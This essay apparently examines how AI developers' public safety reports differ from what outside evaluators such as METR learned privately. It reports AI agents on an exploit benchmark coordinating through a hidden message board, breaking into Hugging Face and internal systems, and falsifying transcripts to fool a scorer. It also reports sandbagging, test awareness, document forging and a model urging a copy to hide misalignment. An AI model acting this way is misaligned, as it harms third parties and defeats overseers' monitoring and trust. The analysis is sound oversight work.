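Later that month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave the result in a table: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The text above the table refers readers to the part of the public system card with the original answers. A reader who followed that reference could have found the five positive answers, but someone who read only the *Risk Report* would have had no reason to suspect them.

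The survey also mattered more in the Risk Report than in the system card. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required a certain level of security and a written argument that Anthropic had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic already applied that security to Opus 4.6, and it had promised to write the argument either way so that compliance would not depend on a subjective judgment about the model's abilities. In the Risk Report, the survey became the main support for rating the catastrophic risk from automated research "very low". This was the most favourable of the report's four ratings. Anthropic called two of the other risks "very low but not negligible" and the third "low" with substantial uncertainty.

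### The missing answer

METR first objected to the "0 of 16" wording in its March review of the sabotage report. It wrote that the phrase "somewhat overstates the results", given the five original answers, and worried that contacting those people might have pressured them to change their minds. It called this a minor issue. METR also wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones, which was a natural but incorrect reading of the system card.

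The mistake emerged during METR's next review. From 6 March, Anthropic gave a small METR team a private document that listed the survey questions and described the follow-up. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed in correspondence that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different".

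METR concluded that the sentence in the Risk Report was "not accurate" because one participant had answered a different question and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR proposed saying that this participant "did not directly answer the question" and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

If the employee had an easier task in mind, it doesn't follow that they believed the model fell short, but their original positive answer shouldn't count as a yes either. Anthropic's reading is therefore understandable, and the system card's phrase about a "different threshold" arguably covers the case.

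METR (2026) classed the miscount as a significant issue when it published the review on 8 May. It is one of the clearest disclosure gaps in Anthropic's reports, because Anthropic gave its evaluator a fact that contradicted a more favourable public statement. There is no evidence that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, and the disclosure to METR suggests that it wasn't trying to hide the fact.

METR found a second, smaller difference that also favoured Anthropic. The questionnaire asked about "modest" improvements in scaffolding, but Anthropic dropped the word from the Risk Report. An employee could think, without contradiction, that modest improvements would not be enough but a large engineering effort would be. The distinction matters for Opus 4.6. On the code-speeding task, its best speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold was 190-fold, less than half of what it achieved with the experimental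 one.

Anthropic also kept some favourable evidence private. It gave METR an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes, which METR considered meaningful further evidence that the risk was low. Publishing the whole private account would have made the survey look weaker but the overall case that the risk was low somewhat stronger.

### A correction that may not have happened

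On 27 April METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review. The original assessed the Risk Report as it stood. In the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and restore the word "modest", and it dropped both objections.

It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic made these changes. A copy of the Risk Report stored on 26 February, before METR's review, contains the original sentence, and no revised version has been found. A correction would take little work, and Anthropic has already revised the system card to lower a benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%. But fixing only the sentence METR quoted would not be enough, because the claim that none of the 16 believed it also appears twice in the system card, once in the sabotage report, and once in the Risk Report's section on sabotage.

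The uncertainty also affects METR's published record. In its updated review, METR reports no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, but notes in a footnote that this assumes Anthropic made the revision. If Anthropic did not, METR has again reviewed a better report than the public can read. METR recommended that readers use the original version, which avoids this problem.

### Flaws in the questionnaire

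The most serious flaw was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Readers of the system card knew the question was about a 50% chance, but not that respondents couldn't indicate a much lower one. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and another who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer, though a 45% chance would be alarming in an argument that catastrophic risk is very low. METR called this a significant issue and suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

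The framing may also have encouraged negative answers. Anthropic titled the questionnaire "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and introduced it as one of its main inputs on "ruling out or in ASL-4", its next safety level. That wording allows for both outcomes. The label above the most important question was more leading, because it referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might anchor employees towards understating what the model could do, but rated the framing a minor issue and did not object to telling staff what the survey was for.

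Anthropic had already disclosed in the system card that it followed up only with the five people who gave positive answers. The private material added summaries of those conversations. METR saw no reason to suspect strong pressure, though it saw only the summaries.

Following up with only some respondents can bias a result even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose one in five respondents misread the question, whichever way they answered. With five yeses and eleven noes, about one yes and two noes would be mistaken. Checking everyone would raise the number of yeses from five to six, while checking only the yeses would lower it to four. If several of the five had a different threshold in mind, as Anthropic says, some of the other eleven may have too, perhaps one that was harder to meet.

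METR also doubted that employees can judge these things accurately. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of such surveys, particularly when people must estimate the limits of a model they have barely used. The same 16 employees estimated that Opus 4.6 made them between 30% and 700% more productive. Some of that range must reflect differences between their jobs, but such a wide range gives little reason to think the survey is precise.

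### How much the miscount matters

Suppose a share *p* of comparable Anthropic staff would answer yes. The chance that 16 randomly chosen people all answer no is (1 − *p*)^16, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 17%. If the true share were higher, the chance of zero yeses would be below 5%, so 17% is the 95% upper bound. With 15 answers instead of 16, the bound is about 18%.

| How to count the answers | Yes answers | 95% upper bound on the share of staff who would say yes |
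|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's summary | 0 of 16 | 17% |
| Leaving out the missing answer | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| Treating the missing answer as a yes | 1 of 16 | 26% |
| The original answers, before follow-up | 5 of 16 | 55% |

Leaving out the missing answer moves the bound by only one percentage point. Even counting it as a yes changes the bound much less than deciding whether to trust the follow-up, which makes the difference between 17% and 55%. All these figures also somewhat overstate the survey's value, because they treat the 16 staff members as a random sample, when Anthropic picked them deliberately.

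The answer scale matters more than any of this. The bounds apply to the share of staff who would say yes, not the probability that the model could do the job. Anthropic could have surveyed a thousand people, received a thousand noes and still not known whether they typically thought the chance was 1% or 45%. A larger sample would have narrowed the bounds without revealing those estimates, which is presumably why METR rated the small sample a minor issue and the coarse scale a significant one. METR rated the miscount as severely as the scale, which makes sense as a judgment about accurate reporting, although the miscount hardly affects the statistics.

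### The right conclusion on weak evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it found the Risk Report's evidence inadequate. It said it would "likely disagree" if it had only that evidence, and the extra material Anthropic had privately supplied was not enough either. METR relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence, after months of public use, of credible reports of Opus 4.6 substantially automating any dangerous field of research.

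Most of that public use came after Anthropic published its rating in February, so readers at the time had much less reason to accept the rating. A company also can't use this kind of evidence to decide whether to release a model. METR noted that its review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by then.

METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that risk stays low while a model cannot fully automate research. It said AI could speed up progress dramatically well before that point, for example if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose only the overall direction. Even an improved survey could correctly find that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher and still miss such a speedup. METR recommended that Anthropic also report earlier signs of acceleration, such as gains in the efficiency of its algorithms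 and its spending on different inputs to research.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's next Risk Report, out by August, rated the danger from automated research "low", with noticeably less conviction than before. The blog treated the rating as unchanged. The February report did use "low" in one passage, but its formal rating was "very low".

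## What evaluators are told before a model's release

A pre-release evaluation is short, and the evaluator depends on the developer for access and information. In November 2025 METR had about two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI was about to launch. METR received an early version on 4 November and sent OpenAI a list of questions the next day. It received a second version on 7 November, and OpenAI answered the most important questions on 10 November. On 12 November OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the second version, so METR collected its main results after that date. It gave OpenAI a draft report on 14 November and published on 19 November. If OpenAI had not disclosed the bug, METR might well have published results for a faulty model.

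A test score can understate a model's abilities if the company knows a better way to run the model than the evaluators used, or if training has suppressed an ability that a little more training would bring back. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Evaluators look for signs of sandbagging in the model's chain of thought, but this works only if training has not taught the model to keep those signs out.

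In an earlier test, METR's automated monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. As a rough calculation, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If the monitor finds nothing, the evaluator should lower that estimate to about 2%. But if training has made the model's reasoning look harmless, so that the monitor would catch only 10% of cases, the estimate should fall only to about 9%. The evaluator sees the same result in both cases, so only the company is in a position to know which estimate applies.

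### The GPT-5 checklist

METR's solution was the assurance checklist, which was new when METR evaluated GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR worked on the model for three weeks and could read its reasoning in some tests. METR estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5, up from 1 hour 30 minutes for o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. An automated monitor found no clear evidence of sandbagging in 789 runs. But METR's staff read transcripts and found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being in a test and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly identified the METR task it was working on.

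METR thought a sufficiently capable model could undermine tests like these. But it thought GPT-5 could do so consistently without detection only if its abilities had made an unlikely jump, or if its written reasoning reflected its actual reasoning much less faithfully than METR supposed. METR asked OpenAI for background information that would reveal such a jump. OpenAI published a summary of some of its answers in the system card, and METR published a similar summary for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

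| What METR needed to assume | OpenAI on GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no reason to hide things | No artificial suppression of relevant abilities; no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning | The same |
| The model is not suddenly much better at sandbagging or sabotage | METR's results fit the growth in training compute; no particular reason to think the reasoning harder to monitor than METR would assume | The same |
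| METR's results match what OpenAI's researchers know | No known contradicting evidence; no known techniques or internal tools that drastically improve performance | No known contradicting evidence; OpenAI has shared any such techniques or tools with METR |
| The model has no unexpectedly easy chance to sabotage OpenAI's evidence, safety or security | Not in the published summary | OpenAI does not rely on the model for critical safety work, and some human oversight covers security-critical tasks |
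| The assumptions behind METR's six-month forecast are reasonable | Not in the published summary | OpenAI shared confidential information about them |

OpenAI's first answer ruled out only *direct* training pressure on the reasoning. To support the assumption, METR needed to know about any training that would encourage the model to hide things. Elsewhere in the same system card, OpenAI describes giving GPT-5 impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting that it could not do them. This training was meant to make the model honest with users, but the same network produces both the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding the answer could also change the reasoning. There is no evidence that this happened to GPT-5, but OpenAI's published answer doesn't rule it out.

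The third answer changed subtly. In August OpenAI said it knew of no technique or tool that would drastically improve performance. In November it said it had shared any it knew of, which would be true whether it knew of none or several. METR tried Codex, OpenAI's own software for running the model on coding tasks, and found that it seemed to do worse than METR's setup.

Sato listed three things that METR redacted from its public GPT-5 report: further details and the exact wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context on an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August, six days before the launch.

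The checklist wording is probably the most important of these for outsiders. OpenAI called the entries in its table "summarized example assertions", so they are neither complete nor verbatim, and they may omit important qualifications from the original answers. The longer extracts would have helped readers judge how worrying GPT-5's awareness of tests was. The context on the interim report might have shown whether OpenAI acted on METR's early findings. In the system card, OpenAI included METR's warning that if METR had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed by the time it got access. Some risks METR studies, such as theft of the model, arise while the model is still inside the company.

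According to OpenAI, its answers gave METR much higher confidence in METR's conclusions than in earlier pre-release evaluations. But METR wrote in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it had not independently verified OpenAI's statements and was assuming they were true. That assumption matters because Anthropic's first answer to a similar question about training pressure turned out to be unreliable.

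METR's confidence in its forecast for OpenAI's models rests partly on information the public hasn't seen. METR estimated that the models' time horizon would be at most about 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and used 20 hours as a cautious upper bound. The estimate allowed for OpenAI having had a similarly capable model internally 60 days before release, a figure METR chose itself. OpenAI then gave METR confidential information that made it more confident in the 20-hour bound, but readers don't know how far ahead OpenAI's internal models were.

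### Seventeen recommendations on gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it asked outsiders to criticise the methods and results of its risk tests instead of repeating similar experiments, because such experiments take a lot of resources. The model's weights are free to download, so anyone can retrain it and OpenAI can't take it back. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company therefore trained the model as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, OpenAI used tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, it used hacking exercises called "capture-the-flag" challenges.

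The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. They also met OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI considered recommendations in scope only if they met certain conditions, including that it could carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

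METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and counted five of the urgent ones as implemented:

- OpenAI reran a biology test called ProtocolQA on a corrected version, because the earlier version had overestimated performance.
- It trained the model on laboratory protocols with deliberate errors, which resemble the questions in ProtocolQA.
- It published a plot, for one test, of how performance changes with the computing power the model uses to answer.
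- It defined the resources that its imagined attacker would have.
- It published results that help to separate refusals from real inability.

OpenAI adopted only three of METR's other eleven suggestions. Overall, it adopted five of the seven suggestions for drawing out the model's full abilities, but two of the six for more tests, including the urgent one on ProtocolQA.

OpenAI said in the model card that it had incorporated nine recommendations and explained its choices. METR's table adds up to eight, plus one that METR considered partly addressed. Counting that one as adopted would give OpenAI's figure, so the two organizations most likely counted differently, and the discrepancy hardly matters.

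The partly addressed recommendation, which matters more, was that OpenAI set clear criteria for classifying a model as "High" capability, the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has published a definition of High in words, which for biology is that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. METR wanted to know which test results would count. The earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. If a model must beat all four to be rated High, ProtocolQA alone could decide the rating.

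OpenAI first replied that it used a "holistic process" covering test results, threat models, safeguards and more. When METR asked again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, how it had chosen them, or how the pre-registration worked. These replies can both be true, since a company could set numerical thresholds and still use judgment about the result. But OpenAI had told the public in the model card that the default model did not reach its "indicative thresholds" for High capability, and neither METR nor any other outsider could check that claim against the thresholds.

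When METR's draft review discussed OpenAI's criteria, it mentioned differences between the published paper and the earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it considers the contents of pre-release drafts confidential. METR complied and disclosed the removal in a footnote, adding that its conclusions had not changed. The removal concerned METR's main remaining disagreement with OpenAI, and it kept readers from learning how OpenAI's public account of its criteria had developed. The differences themselves may have been innocent, since authors revise drafts for many reasons.

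### Advice against release, in the company's own document

Companies do sometimes publish evaluators' unfavourable findings. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 includes results from Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people using them. Apollo found deceptive actions in about 4% of its test runs, half the rate for o3. These tests are designed to provoke deception, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. The card also includes Apollo's finding that GPT-5 regularly reasoned about the purpose of the tests, which made it harder to tell whether the model was honest or was behaving well to pass.

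Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, either publicly or inside Anthropic. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card in May 2025, with examples such as the model forging legal documents and leaving hidden notes for later copies of itself. Anthropic said it had found similar problems in the early version, had worked on them, and expected such behaviour to be far rarer in the released model.

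This is good evidence that a system card can contain an evaluator's worst private finding. But a company risks fairly little by publishing bad news about a version it did not release, because it can also report that it fixed the problem. For the released version, readers had to rely mainly on Anthropic's own tests. A company would find it much harder to publish similar advice received about a finished model days before its launch, and no company is known to have done so.

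### Three weeks without a model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which is Google's name for a system card. The company told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model's safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a card on 16 April, after the public had been using the model for about three weeks. The card was only a few pages long, and outside experts complained that it included too little information about tests for dangerous capabilities.

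Google's reply has some merit, since a company may want to try out a model before it writes the final documentation. But calling a model "experimental" doesn't reduce the risk if many people can use it. The delay was a disclosure gap only if Google had given its test results to an outsider before 16 April; otherwise, everyone outside the company waited equally long.

Outside evaluators offered little help in this case. METR tested a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro before September 2025, but none of the fifteen evaluation reports listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* is about a Google model. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. It produced the other three, on DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, without any company's involvement, so it had no private answers to compare with the public record.

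### The 2026 summaries

By 2026 the private information had become more important, partly because the tests had become less informative. In June, OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, another version without guardrails, and access to the raw chain of thought. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup, which made the time-horizon estimates unreliable. METR relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement.

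METR's summary also disclosed that the internal incidents OpenAI had privately reported to it included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR described these attempts only in general terms, without giving the number of incidents or their details, so readers could not tell how common or serious the problem was.

Readers often learn about government testing from company documents too. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 included cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Such tests can provide an independent view of a model's hacking ability, but the institute is less able to vouch for safeguards that change after its tests, as GPT-5.5's did.

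METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, for ten business days and used five tasks to test its abilities. METR asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

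In that card's executive summary, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, and that "external testing produced findings consistent with this determination." But METR had stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. According to thezvi, the estimate in the card was a speedup of at least 1.5 times, which would fit a true figure below two, such as 1.6, or above it, such as 2.5. Anthropic's sentence was therefore accurate, but it made METR's evidence sound more supportive than it was.

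Six weeks later METR published a far more thorough assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, which METR had begun before Opus 5.5 came out. Thezvi reports that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including internal ones, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Even in this study, Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

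These findings do not refute the September claim, because Anthropic was referring only to acceleration caused by AI. METR thought AI was probably the main cause of the overall speedup, which would fit with AI accounting for, say, 60% of the extra speed. In that case, AI alone would have caused a 1.6-fold acceleration if progress had doubled, which is below Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", or a 2.2-fold acceleration if progress had tripled, which is above it. METR's range for the overall speedup included both possibilities. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was describing colleagues' research, thought Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

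Anthropic's launch announcement was less clear than the system card about what METR had tested. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company wrote that METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, had tested the model before release. In the next sentence, it called Opus 5.5 its strongest model yet on its own automated alignment audit. METR had not assessed the model's alignment, and it said so in the summary that Anthropic printed in the system card. Someone who read only the announcement could easily have thought that METR had assessed alignment too.

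## AI agent incidents: company accounts and outside investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI publicly described the attack several times over the next five weeks. It also let outside investigators read the agents' records and publish a report, so the public can compare OpenAI's account with one based on the same private evidence.

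The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in software into a working attack. To pass a task, an agent must retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, by exploiting one specified weakness. Some tasks are impossible, which the test's designers did not intend.

### Five weeks of public statements

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, unaware that the agents were its own, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI realized on 20 July that the agents were its own and published its first account a day later.

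In that post, OpenAI (2026) blamed a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". It wrote that they were "hyperfocused" on the test and broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions. It did not say how many agents took part or that they had communicated with one another, but it called the findings preliminary.

People in the industry soon asked for more details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that on 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the incident. The next day, a spokesperson promised a technical report but didn't say when it would come out. On 28 July OpenAI added to its post that the "pre-release model" was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that the agents had also got into four accounts on other services. A day later it announced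 an outside assessment by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

The next big disclosure came on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, where two OpenAI employees revealed that the agents had coordinated through an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems (SC Media, 2026). They also described an earlier break-in at OpenAI itself. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the break-in had caused an outage in early July, after which OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Willison (2026) used the video of the talk to work out a timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which begins on 7 May, two months before the attack.

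On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and a shorter blog post. METR and Redwood published their own 91-page report the same day.

OpenAI already knew some of what it left out in July. According to its technical report, in the first hours of 20 July, the day before its first post, OpenAI disabled 311 internal repositories that agents had used for the message board. METR's investigators received a large set of the messages at the end of July. The public first heard of the board on 5 August, about a week later and 15 days after OpenAI's first post. This delay is a mild disclosure gap, and OpenAI had a decent excuse for it, because it was still closing the holes the agents had used.

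Another sentence in OpenAI's first post, from July, could easily have led readers to believe that the company had caught the attack on Hugging Face. After describing the break-in there, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The technical report shows that OpenAI did detect something by itself, but the alert on 19 July concerned unusual activity in its own systems, with no sign at the time of a link to Hugging Face. OpenAI made the link after finding stolen Hugging Face credentials and asking Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials while responding to the attack.

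The statement of 28 July was also narrower than it sounded. OpenAI wrote that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. In August it disclosed that a different model, from the same family as its next release, Astra, had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services on 19 July. OpenAI stressed that this model was distinct from Astra and not meant for release. The two statements can both be true because the first covered only Hugging Face.

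### Four claims compared

OpenAI's blog post of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), differs in places from the technical report it summarises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contains the investigators' findings.

| | OpenAI's first post, 21 July | Black Hat talk, in Willison's timeline | OpenAI's two documents, 26 August | METR and Redwood, 26 August |
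|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | A combination of models | Many agents sharing a message board | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face server workers | About 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of them in the attack |
| Duration | No start date | 7 May to 20 July | First traces in April, attack on 11–13 July, further activity until 19 July | Almost entirely 7–13 July |
| Concealment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Agents tried to tamper with records, without affecting the logs that OpenAI's graders or monitors see | Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts |
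| Cause | Agents wanted the test solutions | Agents got stuck on tasks they could not complete | Agents wanted solutions; the blog post adds that most already had the flag | Agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked |

The two August accounts give largely different information about the scale of the incident. OpenAI reported damage, such as the four private code repositories that the agents downloaded. Its blog post mentions a "swarm" but does not say how big it was. METR counted the agents involved, because the extent of the breach was outside its remit. The number matters because OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another, and hundreds of them cooperating is a different kind of event from a few escaping separately.

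OpenAI's account of how long the incident lasted is fuller than METR's and less flattering to OpenAI. Its technical report discloses that in late May one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the board. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. Willison's timeline of the Black Hat talk contains neither episode, and METR could not examine them because its agreement excluded OpenAI's own handling of the incident. OpenAI could therefore easily have kept the missed warnings quiet.

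OpenAI's technical report and blog post differ on how seriously to take some early signals. In the report, OpenAI wrote that these signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post it wrote that they "should have". Only the second wording admits a failure, so someone who read only the longer and more technical report got the softer version.

The accounts differ most on concealment. Agents believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify it. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had succeeded, meaning that the transcript showed one action when the agent had taken another. These were small, obvious tests, and METR could not rule out subtler cases, which would be harder to see by design. OpenAI's blog post does not mention the subject, but its technical report says that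 none of the attempts OpenAI had observed to manipulate these records affected the logs "that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

Both claims could be correct if OpenAI's monitors read different logs from the transcripts it gave METR, but it is not clear from either report whether they did. The discrepancy matters because OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident relies heavily on automated monitoring of what agents think and do, which is less useful if agents can falsify its input. METR sent OpenAI a draft with its new findings on 19 August, a week before publication, so OpenAI had a chance to explain the discrepancy. METR could not do the same because it did not see OpenAI's report in advance. The two reports agree that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and showed little interest in deceiving human reviewers.

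The explanation for the attack changed most. OpenAI first wrote that the agents wanted the solutions, and its technical report still describes them as looking for solutions online. METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task within hours of setting up the board, but carried on so that the scorer would accept it as legitimately earned. METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that "the main reason they attacked Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked". OpenAI's blog post comes close to this view and confirms that the real scorer did not check how the flag was obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting it.

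METR's evidence on motives is more mixed than that quotation suggests. METR had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The system found that 97 showed interest in the scorer, but 89 also showed interest in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. When it had to choose a primary motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. METR had no time to check the labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's July explanation was therefore more incomplete than false. It also gave the less worrying motive, since stealing solutions is a more ordinary kind of cheating than researching how to deceive the scorer.

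### What an expert had understood

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three investigators, started work a week before the Black Hat talk and later listed five things she had been wrong about at that point. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had started several others. She had seen reports of agents "leaving notes" for each other but suspected the reports were garbled. She had thought the agents wanted the answers. She had not expected them to sacrifice their own chances on the test to help the group, or to put great effort into falsifying their records.

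Cotra studies this kind of risk for a living, so most other readers of the July statements probably understood no more than she did. But her list is one person's recollection, and OpenAI isn't equally responsible for everything on it. Her mistake about motive could have come straight from OpenAI's first post. Her mistakes about numbers and messaging concerned details the post left out, at least one of which OpenAI could have included at the time. The last two mistakes probably have little to do with OpenAI's wording. The investigators discovered the successful falsification only on their second-to-last day on site, and there is no sign that OpenAI knew about it in July.

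### Six days at OpenAI

Cotra worked with Hjalmar Wijk, also of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data. The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could ask for data but could not retrieve any from OpenAI's systems itself.

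OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the internal service that hosted the board that day, and 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These reasons are sensible, but the dates excluded the first messages in May and the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself. Nearly all the transcripts METR read date from 7 July or later. METR saw only one transcript from before OpenAI wiped the first board on 6 July, and had OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing.

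The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, what they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations in an earlier post. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. METR answered that it had, largely because of the impossible tasks. The question was fair and the answer well supported, but it was also the question most likely to reveal a mitigating circumstance.

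The list leaves out three topics from METR's earlier post: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI addressed the third in its own report, disclosing that training had rewarded some similar cheating, but nobody outside the company has checked that analysis.

### How the data grew

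OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had selected the data or how complete it was.

During the second visit, METR tested this by taking a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR found the authors of only three of those in the transcripts it had. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that METR had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the team back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR chose another 100 messages at random and traced 99 of them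 to an agent in the enlarged set. If the set had covered only 95% of messages, the chance of tracing at least 99 would have been about 4%.

This is a strong check with one weakness. METR drew its sample from a copy of the board that OpenAI made, so the sample could not include any message missing from the copy. METR found other signs that the copy was nearly complete but did not investigate this carefully.

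The extra data changed METR's findings as well as its confidence in them. On the third visit, the investigators first learned that agents had successfully falsified transcripts, and they pieced together most of the agents' large joint projects. At the start of August, METR had told OpenAI it was willing to publish with the smaller data set, as long as the report described the limits clearly. If OpenAI had held METR to that offer, the public report would have been honest but would have missed one of the most important facts.

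Similarly, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff found a fourth case of unauthorised access that the company's own search had missed. If METR had asked only for written answers about the three known incidents, Anthropic might never have opened the transcripts that contained the fourth. Both companies had searched their own records and missed a good deal, although OpenAI's first selection was never meant to be complete. The errors were discovered because an outsider was going to look at the raw material.

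### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could publish the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

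Other redactions cover figures such as the agents' computing budget, details of how their virtual machines restarted, and some context on how OpenAI had trained and used the research model behind about 95% of the activity. METR marked these redactions in the text and stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions."

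Because of the words "except where noted", the statement's assurance covers only removals that METR did not mark. For the passage on restarts, METR added that it did not consider the missing information material. It gave no such assurance about the training and use of the research model, which could well be relevant to why the incident happened. OpenAI's own report provides some of this information, disclosing that the company had trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

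OpenAI's influence also went beyond redaction. METR wrote that it had made "corrections and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to OpenAI's feedback. Two months earlier, METR had reported that OpenAI's review of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation changed neither the conclusions nor the tone. Some of the new edits surely improved the report, since OpenAI's researchers knew the systems better than METR did. But a redaction statement does not cover changes in tone, and readers cannot see the earlier drafts.

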